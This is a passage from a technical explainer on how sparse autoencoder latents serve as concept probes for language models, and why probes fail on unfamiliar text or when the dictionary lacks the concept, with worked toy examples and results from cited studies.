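# Sparse autoencoder concept probes on unfamiliar text, and what happens when the dictionary lacks the concept

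## How a sparse autoencoder becomes a concept detector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break a language model's internal state into parts a person can examine. The state is a long list of numbers, and individual entries rarely correspond to anything with a name. An SAE re-expresses the list as a weighted sum of a few units, called latents, drawn from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Many latents are active on recognisable material, such as text in one language or mentions of one sort of place. Researchers can therefore build a detector for a given concept, called a concept probe, by monitoring the latent that seems to track it or by training a small classifier on several latents.

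Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer language model. Later SAEs were much larger. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Probes that use such dictionaries often score well on text similar to their training data. Other text is harder because its wording, source or subject may differ, and the concept may have no latent of its own.

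### From a sentence to a sparse code

Suppose we want a probe to detect whether a text mentions a drug side effect, and the text is "The new tablets gave her a rash." The language model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has one vector per token, called the activation $h$. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, $h$ has 2,304 entries. The layers also carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at "rash" can also reflect the tablets.

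The SAE then encodes and decodes:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = D z + c$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one latent and measures how far $h$ points in a certain direction, and $b$ shifts the result up or down. The function $f$ sets most of these values to zero, which gives the sparse code $z$. Decoding multiplies each nonzero value by that latent's column in the matrix $D$, then adds up the scaled columns and a constant vector $c$. If only a "rash" latent (value 3.1) and a "tablets" latent (value 1.4) are active, the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is 3.1 times the "rash" column plus 1.4 times the "tablets" column plus $c$. The reconstruction error, $h - \hat{h}$, is the part of $h$ that this sum doesn't match.

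Much of the difference between SAE designs comes from $f$, which the literature calls the activation function (not to be confused with the activation itself, $h$). Three choices of $f$ are common, and applying them to five raw values is enough to show how they differ.

| Choice of $f$ | What it keeps | Code for raw values 3.1, 1.4, 0.6, 0.2, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive value | 3.1, 1.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0 |
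| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | values above the threshold, unchanged | 3.1, 1.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, K = 1 | the K largest values | 3.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) applied JumpReLU to SAEs to prevent false positives. A latent's raw value is often slightly positive when the concept it tracks is absent from the text, and ReLU lets that value through. Lowering $b$ removes these false positives but also lowers the values that should stay. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged.

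The choice of activation function affects which latents a probe can use. TopK keeps only the K largest values, where K is usually in the tens or hundreds. It would keep a raw value of 1.4 for "rash" in a simple sentence, but set it to zero in a sentence where K other latents have larger values. JumpReLU keeps the value only if it exceeds a threshold, which was learned from other text during training.

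Training adjusts all these numbers to make one quantity small over a large sample of activations:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse. $S$ may be the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty) or the number of active latents (L0), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. TopK needs no penalty, since $f$ already fixes the number of active latents. Suppose $h$ has a component of size $a$ along one latent's unit-length direction, and no other active latent covers it. Using the latent lowers the squared error by $a^2$ and, under L0, adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it lowers the total only when $a^2 > \lambda$. Under L1 the best latent value is $a - \lambda/2$, so L1 SAEs produce values that are systematically a little too small.

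The training objective does not specify any particular concept, side effects included. A latent for a concept emerges only if it helps reconstruct activations efficiently, and a latent for a concept that is rare in the SAE's training text helps little. The evidence that useful latents emerge is empirical. Gao and colleagues tested single latents on 61 labelled classification tasks and found that scores improved as SAE training went on, even though the training used no labels. They also pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct activations perfectly and have no meaningful structure, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that latents correspond to concepts. A dictionary can also have far fewer working latents than its size suggests. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were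 alive, meaning active at least once in 10 million tokens.

### Three probes

Training the probe requires labeled texts, some that mention a side effect and some that do not. Choosing the negatives takes as much care as choosing the positives. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians, which cannot separate "politician" from "person" if its negatives are random words. Similarly, a side-effect probe whose negatives are recipes and match reports will probably learn to detect medical text in general.

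A dense probe is a logistic regression applied directly to $h$, without the SAE. It multiplies each of the 2,304 entries of $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and an intercept, and converts the sum $u$ to a probability with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$.

A k-sparse probe works on the code. Gurnee and colleagues devised the method for neurons, the language model's own units, and later work carried it over to latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, encode every training text, compute each latent's mean value over the positives and over the negatives, and keep the $k$ latents for which the two means differ most:

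$$I = \text{top-}k_i \; \left|\, \bar{z}_i^{\,+} - \bar{z}_i^{\,-} \right|$$

They then fit a logistic regression on those latents alone, with $k$ at 16 or 128. Selecting latents by difference in means is quick, but it tends to favour latents that are often active. Suppose a "hair loss" latent takes the value 6 on 2% of the positives and zero everywhere else. Its difference in means is 0.12. A vague "medicine" latent that averages 1.5 on positives and 1.0 on negatives scores 0.5, so it ranks higher, even though the hair-loss latent never fires on a negative.

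A single-latent probe is the case $k = 1$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) emphasize this case most in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, because a concept that maps to one latent is the easiest for a person to interpret. Gao and colleagues chose the latent more thoroughly, by fitting a one-input logistic regression to each latent and keeping the best.

The autoencoder produces a list of latent values for each token, but the probe needs one list for the whole text, so the values have to be pooled. Last-token probing uses only the final token's list and relies on the language model having carried the relevant information that far. Mean pooling averages each latent over all tokens, and max pooling takes its highest value. If the "rash" latent reaches 8 at one token of a 400-token letter and is zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.02 and its maximum is 8. But max pooling also picks up stray activations,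 which are more likely to occur in longer texts. If a latent misfired independently at one token in a thousand, about 10% of 100-token forum posts would contain a stray activation, compared with about 86% of 2,000-token hospital reports. Moving from posts to reports would then cause many more false alarms, even though the latent misfired at the same rate per token.

Pooling can also bias a comparison if only one of the probes uses it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the dense baseline on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they max-pooled across tokens. The latter figure fell to 8.7% when the dense probe could also pool, through a learned weighting of the tokens.

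Finally, the detector flags a text if the probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more of the real cases (higher recall) but makes a larger share of the flags wrong (lower precision). Gurnee and colleagues treat the balance between precision and recall as a clue to what a unit tracks. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit tracks something narrower than the concept, as when a "rash" latent is used to detect all side effects. If none of the selected latents is active, the probability depends only on the intercept, so every such text gets the same probability.

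Most studies compare probes by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Sparse codes produce many ties at zero, which can make AUROC look high even when a latent misses most positives. If a latent is never active on negatives and is active on a fraction $r$ of positives, its AUROC is $r + (1-r)/2 = (1+r)/2$, so a latent with no false alarms that misses 60% of positives scores 0.7. AUROC also doesn't reflect changes in scale. If every score halves on a new source of text, AUROC stays the same, but a threshold chosen on the old source may miss nearly every positive.

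### Unfamiliar to what?

An SAE probe depends on three sets of training text. The language model learned from an enormous corpus. The SAE learned from activations on a sample that is usually much smaller. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses 28.7 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, while Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for GPT-4. The probe learned from labelled examples, at most 1,024 per task in the main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text is text unlike the training data, so the term is unclear unless one specifies whether that data is the language model's, the SAE's or the probe's.

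Hospital shorthand ("pt c/o rash p̄ amox") might be common in the language model's training data but rare in the SAE's. Then $h$ may well encode the side effect while the SAE's code does not, so a dense probe could use information that a sparse probe lacks. Package leaflets might be familiar to both networks but new to a probe trained on labelled forum posts, and adding a few hundred labelled leaflets would probably fix that. A drug released after the language model's training ended is new to the language model, the SAE and the probe, and no probe can recover from $h$ information that the model did not compute.

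In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they ask readers to treat as preliminary, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues built detectors for prompts about biological weapons. They report that the three datasets must match, even in whether the text includes the tags that mark the human's and the assistant's turns in a chat. Oversampling biology in the SAE's training text improved the detectors on every test set except the one labelled "human".

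What has changed also matters. In the simpler case, called covariate shift, only the style or source of the text is new, and the rule that connects a text to its label stays the same. Kantamneni and colleagues built tests of this kind, some of them by translation. One latent identified English prompts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 when the prompts were in French. The latent was tied to the English words, even though the French prompts contained the same concept.

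The other case is a new concept. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive gambling, so "since the new tablets he is at the casino every night" mentions a side effect. If a probe's positive training examples were all about rashes and nausea, nothing in them would have led it to select a gambling latent. The dictionary may still contain one, in which case retraining the probe with a few gambling examples would add it. If the dictionary has no suitable latent, more labels may not help. The probe's output doesn't distinguish these two situations, because the probe fails to flag the sentence in both.

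### Why sparse probes looked likely to transfer better

The code is a function of $h$, so it cannot contain any information about the text that $h$ lacks. If sparse probes do better on new text, it must be because the right pattern is easier to find among the latents than among the raw entries of $h$.

Gurnee and colleagues originally argued, for neurons, that a probe with few inputs is biased toward simple rules and has too little capacity to memorise correlations that merely accompany the concept. A dense probe with 2,304 weights and 1,000 labelled texts can generally separate the classes perfectly even if the labels are random, and only a penalty on the weights limits this overfitting. A probe with sixteen weights on latents fixed in advance could not come close to separating random labels. SAEs added a second reason, that the inputs might already be concepts. Templeton and colleagues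 described the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet as multilingual and multimodal. If a latent responds to side effects in both Korean and English, it should matter little which language the probe was trained on.

Some early evidence supported this. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues translated one of their test sets into several languages and encodings, and measured an AUROC of 0.96 for the probe on latents and 0.9 for the probe on raw activations. But this was one task, and the SAE was trained on a mix heavy in biology.

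The capacity argument is also incomplete, because the sixteen weights are selected from the whole dictionary of 16,000 or more latents. With few labels, some latents will separate the classes by luck. Sparsity also doesn't help when the training data contains an accidental difference between the classes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. It was active mainly on punctuation, and ChatGPT's texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often. The dense probe had picked up the same difference.

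They found no consistent advantage for SAE probes across 113 datasets, with or without distribution shift. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues reply that improved SAEs, including their own, have since answered these objections, but they call their own gains marginal on the benchmark developed from those datasets.

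## Why a missing concept may leave nothing to read

A probe on the sparse code can respond to a concept only if the concept changes the code. If no latent is dedicated to the concept, the concept's effect on the code may be small, misleading or exactly zero. The effect depends mainly on the angles between the concept's direction and the encoder's rows.

### A direction without a latent

Assume that the language model represents a concept as a direction, so that when a text involves the concept, $h$ gains a component of size $a$ along a unit vector $v$. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and most SAE work starts from it. The encoder's raw values, before the activation function $f$ acts on them, become

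$$W_{\text{enc}}(h + av) + b = (W_{\text{enc}}h + b) + a\,W_{\text{enc}}v$$

Only the last term depends on the concept. If $v$ is orthogonal to every encoder row, that term is zero and the input to $f$ is unchanged. The code is therefore the same with and without the concept, whether $f$ is ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK. Any probe on the code gives the same output in both cases, regardless of its size or the number of labelled examples used to train it.

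For example, a toy SAE takes activations with three entries and has two latents, "rash" and "tablets", with dictionary directions (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). Each latent's encoder row equals its dictionary direction, and there are no bias terms. The dictionary lacks two concepts, gambling, with direction (0,0,1), and sunburn, with direction (0.6,0,0.8).

| Activation | $f$ | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
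| Rash: (2,0,0) | ReLU | (2,0) | 0 |
| Rash and gambling: (2,0,0) + 3(0,0,1) | ReLU | (2,0) | 9 |
| Sunburn: 3(0.6,0,0.8) | ReLU | (1.8,0) | 5.76 |
| Sunburn: 3(0.6,0,0.8) | JumpReLU, threshold 2 | (0,0) | 9 |

Gambling leaves the code at (2,0) and raises the squared error from 0 to 9. The lost component remains in the reconstruction error, but a probe on the code does not receive that error. Sunburn overlaps with the "rash" row, so it activates that latent at 1.8. A mild rash with activation (1.8,0,0) would give the same code, so a side-effect probe cannot distinguish the two cases. JumpReLU removes this false reading, but it also removes the only evidence in the code that the text contained anything.

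The leak also depends on what else is in the text. Adding the sunburn component to the original rash activation gives a first raw value of 3.8, which exceeds the threshold of 2, so sunburn appears as a more severe rash. TopK can instead hide the leak if other latents take all K places.

Leaks into unrelated latents are usually small in a real dictionary. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the largest cosine between $v$ and 16,384 random rows would be about 0.08. If the rows have unit length, a concept component of size 10 raises the most affected latent's raw value by about 0.8, which a threshold of 1 would remove. But real rows are not random, and Templeton and colleagues found that latents with neighbouring directions tend to have related meanings. The larger leaks therefore probably go to latents for similar concepts, so a missing concept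 would tend to look like one of those.

### How strictly "undetectable" holds

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, gives the general rule. Let $Y$ be the label (whether the text involves the concept) and $s$ the probe's score. The mutual information $I(Y;h)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since the code is computed from $h$ and the score from the code,

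$$I(Y;s) \le I(Y;z) \le I(Y;h)$$

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) describes an SAE as a communication system in which the sender and receiver share the SAE's weights, and the sender transmits only the code. A probe on latents also receives only the code, so however well it uses the code, it cannot recover information the code leaves out.

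The inequality gives an upper bound, not the size of the loss. In the orthogonal case, the loss is total if the rest of $h$ has the same distribution in positive and negative texts, because the code then has the same distribution in both classes and every probe on it has an AUROC of 0.5. Real texts rarely meet this condition. A text about gambling also mentions casinos and money, which may have their own latents, so a probe can score well even if $v$ has no effect on the code.

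Strict orthogonality is also rare. A vector can be orthogonal to every encoder row only if the rows don't span the space, and an SAE for Gemma-2-2B has at least about 16,000 rows for 2,304 dimensions. If the rows span the space, one could solve for $h$ exactly from the raw values, so the linear step loses nothing and all the loss happens when $f$ sets values to zero. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) gives some evidence that this loss matters in practice, because when an SAE was very sparse, a linear classifier for ImageNet photographs did better with the raw values from before the activation function.

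If 100 latents are active on a token, small changes in $h$ affect the code only through those 100 rows. $f$ therefore removes changes in at least 2,204 dimensions of $h$, unless they are large enough to switch another latent on. A faint concept may fail to show up in the code for one sentence but show up in the next, where a related latent is already active.

The claim that a missing concept "cannot be detected" holds more strictly for some kinds of probe than for others. It is strictly true for every probe on the code when $v$ is orthogonal to all rows. For a single-latent probe it is true almost by definition, because there is no latent for the concept and the best substitute tracks something else. For a classifier on many latents it has to be tested, since a combination of latents may identify a concept that none of them tracks. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for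 large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

There is some evidence that codes carry concepts in this diffuse way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs trained with some of their weights held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on the sparse-probing tasks of SAEBench, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. If dedicated latents were essential, the gap should have been much wider. But the comparison is imperfect, because an SAE with random dictionary directions still learns its encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and because the benchmark's concepts are mostly common ones, such as sentiment, that may affect much of $h$.

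### Rare concepts and limited width

Under an L0 penalty, a latent reduces the loss by $a^2 - \lambda$ each time its concept occurs. If the concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the average reduction per token is $p(a^2 - \lambda)$. Take $\lambda = 1$. A strong but rare concept, with $a^2 = 9$ and one occurrence per million tokens, gives a reduction of 0.000008 per token. A faint concept with $a^2 = 1.1$ that occurs once per thousand tokens gives 0.0001, about twelve times as much. When the number of latents is limited, using one for the faint concept therefore lowers the loss more, and training may leave the strong concept without a latent.

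*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how an SAE allocates its latents. In the simplest version, every concept is a single direction of equal strength, and the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent concepts. Mencattini and colleagues reach a similar result under simplifying assumptions, which include that concepts are orthogonal and that each latent represents one concept. They find that leaving out a concept adds only its probability to the average error, which is 0.000001 for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens. Omitting such a concept therefore barely changes the reconstruction error averaged over ordinary text, however important the concept is to the person building the probe.

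In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured this effect by looking for latents dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short phrase naming each item, took the five latents most active on the final token, and had the model explain each one. A human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the item. They did this for 100 to 200 items in each category, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

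Larger dictionaries covered rarer items. In each dictionary, an item had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The three dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents, so the largest had about even odds of including something mentioned once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have even odds of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary also missed much of the model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in that dictionary.

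These estimates come from one language model and from SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the frequencies are rough. The researchers counted occurrences by searching for names, so the verb "lead" counted as the metal. They also couldn't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text from that of its frequency in the language model's, because the two sets of text were very similar. If frequency in the SAE's training text matters, training an SAE on a single field should help with concepts that are rare on the web.

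Many published probing experiments use dictionaries of around 16,000 latents. Under the 2024 rule, a concept would have an even chance of being in such a dictionary if it occurred about once in 16,000 tokens. That figure is only a rough guide, because these dictionaries are about sixty times smaller than any that Templeton and colleagues tested. Still, most individual drug side effects are surely much rarer than that in web text.

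Widening a dictionary adds fewer new concepts than latents, because some of the added latents represent finer versions of concepts the dictionary already covers. One "San Francisco" latent in the 1-million-latent SAE became two in the 4-million-latent SAE and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also gained new concepts, including a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest.

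Michaud and colleagues show how this splitting could use up latents that rarer concepts need. Some concepts vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its error by dividing the circle into smaller arcs, each with its own latent. Suppose such a concept occurs on 1% of tokens, and its error with $n$ latents is $n^{-0.5}$. One more latent then lowers the average error by about $0.005\,n^{-1.5}$. The first latent for a separate concept that occurs once per million tokens lowers it by 0.000001, so the common concept would take about 290 latents before the rare one got any. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. When their toy concepts also varied in strength, which may be more realistic, the benefit of extra latents levelled off early.

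Even an SAE wide enough to represent every concept can miss some. In a synthetic test with exactly as many latents as planted directions, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them frequent ones, when some directions were much more frequent than others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also divides synthetic directions by frequency in its test design, counting the 4,096 most frequent as inside an SAE with 4,096 latents and the other 12,288 as outside it.

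Training may also merge concepts that often occur together. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for two equally common concepts, "rash" and "antibiotic", with orthogonal unit directions. Among tokens that involve at least one of them, a fraction $q$ involve both. A latent dedicated to "rash" leaves an average squared error of $(1+q)/2$ because it misses "antibiotic" every time. A latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs them perfectly when they occur together and leaves an error of 0.5 when only one occurs. Its average error is $(1-q)/2$, which is lower by $q$.

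But the merged latent takes the value 0.71 both for a rash without an antibiotic and for an antibiotic without a rash. A probe that uses it may do well on clinic letters, where the two appear together, and fail on a forum where people discuss antibiotics that cured them. Mencattini and colleagues observed similar merging during training. A small SAE began with nearly one concept per latent, but its latents rotated towards mixtures of concepts because this lowered its error.

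### Concepts that do not fit the encoder

Even a frequent concept can lack a dedicated latent if the encoder cannot isolate it. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. In a TopK autoencoder, only the k largest latents stay active, and each latent is active within a set of wedges spreading from a point. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these shapes and argues that each shape builds in an assumption about how the language model arranges its concepts.

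Suppose, for example, that mild, moderate and severe reactions lie at 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. A latent that is active at 2 and inactive at 1 is also active at 3, with a larger value, so no single ReLU latent can represent "moderate". Two latents together can. If the first is $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and the second is $\text{ReLU}(x-2)$, the first minus twice the second equals 0, 1 and 0 for the three levels. A k-sparse probe could therefore learn a concept that every single-latent probe would miss.

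Hindupur and colleagues tested the idea on artificial clusters in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but stayed below about 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. Another test used five clusters in 128 dimensions that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK rebuilt a cluster well only when K was larger than the number of directions along which it varied, because TopK allows the same number of active latents for simple and complicated concepts.

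*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a plain-language account of this work, makes the stronger claim that a latent never activates for a concept outside the bounds its encoder imposes. The researchers' own two-dimensional test suggests a milder effect, because the ReLU latents did activate for the awkward cluster, but also for its neighbours. A probe would therefore give false alarms more often than it would miss the concept. Flat cuts are much more restrictive in two dimensions than in 2,304, so the size of the effect in a large language model is uncertain. However, the researchers did find lower ReLU and JumpReLU scores for some parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

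Larger language models seem to arrange some concepts along curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for temperature, age, colour and the days of the week in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE could represent such a curve with a few latents that are always active together, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. In practice they found a mixture, which they call dilution, in which many redundant latents take part and only some are specific to one stretch. If "high fever" is a stretch of the temperature curve, its information may be spread over several latents, none of which has a label that mentions fever. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs well must still preserve the shape of the curve in its code. Curved concepts are therefore a smaller problem for a classifier that uses many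 latents than for someone choosing one.

### Four causes of a failed probe

A latent missing from the dictionary is only one possible reason a sparse probe fails to flag a text that involves the concept. The language model may not represent the concept, or a suitable latent may exist but activate unreliably. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanied the concept in its training data.

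An unreliable latent is easy to overlook because researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at texts where it is active. Templeton and colleagues examined one that responded to many kinds of programming error, including division by zero. It was active on the misspelling "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code but not on the same misspelling in English directions, so it might seem to be a typo detector from the code examples alone. A probe's missed cases depend on how often the latent is active when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues report that this was much harder to measure than how often the concept is present when the latent is active.

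Looking through the dictionary doesn't show which cause is responsible either. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used latents to search for topics that popular benchmarks neglect, and found 314 latents that a set of ten benchmarks barely activated. They note that the method can find gaps only for concepts the SAE represents. A topic with no latent can't appear among the results, even if the benchmarks neglect it completely.

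A more informative test is to train and test four probes on labelled examples of the new text: a dense probe on $h$, the same kind of probe on the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, a linear classifier on the full code, and a k-sparse probe. The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause, assuming plenty of labels and negatives that differ from the positives only in the concept.

| Why the original probe failed | Dense, on $h$ | Dense, on $\hat{h}$ | Full code | k-sparse |
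|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model lacks the concept | low | low | low | low |
| The dictionary lacks the concept | high | usually lower | varies with what leaks into other latents | low |
| A latent exists but activates unreliably | high | somewhat lower | fairly high if other latents cover the missed cases | middling, rising with $k$ |
| The original probe learned a correlate | high | high | high | high |

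The first comparison, between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, shows how much usable information the SAE has lost. Both probes have 2,304 inputs, so neither has an advantage in capacity. The full code has at least as much information as the reconstruction, since the decoder computes $\hat{h}$ from the code. Any linear probe on the reconstruction, with weights $w$, also has an exact equivalent on the code:

$$w \cdot \hat{h} = w \cdot (Dz + c) = (D^{\top}w) \cdot z + w \cdot c$$

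With unlimited labels, the best full-code probe would do at least as well as the best reconstruction probe. With 1,000 labels and 16,384 inputs, it may overfit and do worse, so a poor full-code score alone doesn't prove that the concept is missing. A k-sparse probe that scores far below the full-code probe suggests that the information is spread over more than $k$ latents, or that the selection step chose the wrong ones.

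Published papers take each of these steps, though often in isolation. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains classifiers on reconstructions, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) trains linear probes on the full dictionary, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) compares probes on the original activations of image models with probes on all latents. Kantamneni and colleagues did not train on all latents in their main method because they hypothesized that a few latents would encode each concept. A gap between their dense and k-sparse probes could therefore come from the SAE or from the selection of latents.

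Synthetic data rules out one of the four causes, that the activations lack the concept, because the researchers put the concepts there themselves. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark, dense probes for the 4,096 most frequent directions reached a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The activations contained the information, so the shortfall must come from the SAE or from how the test reads its latents. Because a dictionary is most likely to include the most frequent directions, unreliable latents plausibly explain part of the shortfall.

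The second and third rows of the table can look alike, but the best single latent helps to tell them apart. If it has high precision and low recall, one can check its raw values on the texts it missed. Values just below the threshold suggest that the latent responds too weakly, while values no higher than on ordinary negatives suggest that it tracks something narrower than the concept.

The bottom row depends on retraining. A probe that learned a correlate fails on the new text because its rule no longer works there, but it can learn a better rule from new labels. The toy SAE shows how this can happen with a missing concept. If no training text mentions a rash, a sunburn probe can be right every time by checking whether the "rash" latent exceeds 0.9. It fails once the new text contains rashes. Retraining won't help if rashes produce the same latent value as sunburn, 1.8, but a dense probe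 could still use the third entry of $h$, which is 2.4 for sunburn and 0 for a rash.

A linear probe on $h$ can score low even when the model has the information, because the information may be at another layer or token, or in a form the probe can't extract. If the form is the problem, a linear probe on the code can occasionally do better because the encoder is nonlinear.

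## Tests in which the missing concept is known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so when a sparse probe fails, researchers can rarely be sure that the dictionary lacked the concept. A few experiments avoid this problem by controlling what goes into the SAE. Most use artificial activations or images, but they show how much a probe can recover from latents that track something else.

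### Planted directions outside the dictionary

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the SAEs learn from artificial activations. Each activation is the sum of a constant vector and a few active directions, each direction scaled by a random strength. The directions come from a set of 16,384 random unit vectors, and the low-numbered ones are active more often. In this set, 10,880 directions form 128 trees. Each parent has four children, a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The other 5,504 directions are independent.

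The main experiment compares 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs and seven sparsity levels. The 4,096 most frequent directions count as inside the SAE, and the rest count as outside. The experiment uses 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some test whether a single direction is active, such as number 1,347 (inside) or number 12,492 (outside). Others test for a combination of two or three directions, which may be all inside, all outside or mixed. Each k-sparse probe is trained on up to 1,024 codes, half of them positive, and its accuracy is measured on up to 3,000 new ones.

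The outside tasks are a negative control. On a benchmark of how well an SAE has learned its directions, scores should not improve because of directions the SAE does not track.

With $k = 16$, probes for single inside directions had an accuracy above 0.99 on almost every trained SAE. For the full set of tasks, the table gives the rank correlation between probe accuracy and dictionary quality across the 35 SAEs. The study measures quality by pairing each latent with a planted direction and averaging the cosines of the pairs. The correlation is 1 if accuracy and quality put the SAEs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

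| Task | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inside direction | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of inside directions | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of inside and outside directions | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One outside direction | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Combination of outside directions | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Better dictionaries gave better probes for inside directions, but not for outside ones. The drop to 0.49 in the first row is probably a ceiling effect, since accuracies above 0.99 leave little variation to rank. The outside probes may have performed better than chance despite a correlation near zero, because the correlation would also be about zero if every SAE gave an accuracy of 0.8 on an outside direction.

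Above-chance accuracy on an outside direction means that other latents carry information about it. Some of that information may come from overlap between the direction and those latents' encoder rows. The rest comes from co-occurrence, which can be strong in this dataset because 6,784 of the 12,288 outside directions have a parent in the inside group. The four levels of the trees contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 directions, and the inside group ends partway through the last level.

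Suppose one latent tracks such a parent perfectly, and the parent is active in 5% of the negatives. The parent is active in every positive, so a probe that reads only this latent gets all the positives and 95% of the negatives right. Its accuracy on balanced data is 97.5%, even though nothing in the dictionary represents the child. Similarly, a latent for skin complaints could detect a missing "hives" concept almost perfectly if the negatives were random web pages, but it would fail if they were about eczema.

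Mixed tasks have a similar weakness. If the task is to detect when an inside and an outside direction are active together, a probe that uses only the inside direction will still classify every positive correctly. It will be wrong only on the negatives where the inside direction is active alone. The high correlations in the third row are therefore weak evidence that probes detected the outside direction.

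The negative control also depends on how often the outside directions are active. On the original data, the correlation for single outside directions at $k = 16$ was 0.23 when the comparison included deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one. It fell to 0.13 when all directions were active half as often, but rose to 0.73 when they were active 1.5 times as often and to 0.67 when their strengths varied more. The study's explanation is that outside directions become readable through correlated inside latents once they are active often enough. These variants used only nine SAEs each, so the figures are rough.

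Saying that a concept is "inside" the dictionary is an assumption based on the concept's frequency and the dictionary's width. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their synthetic test with 3,200 equally frequent directions and 3,200 latents. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions, but a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number per input, recovered only three. A dictionary with enough latents can therefore miss a concept for reasons other than rarity.

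### An image class left out of training

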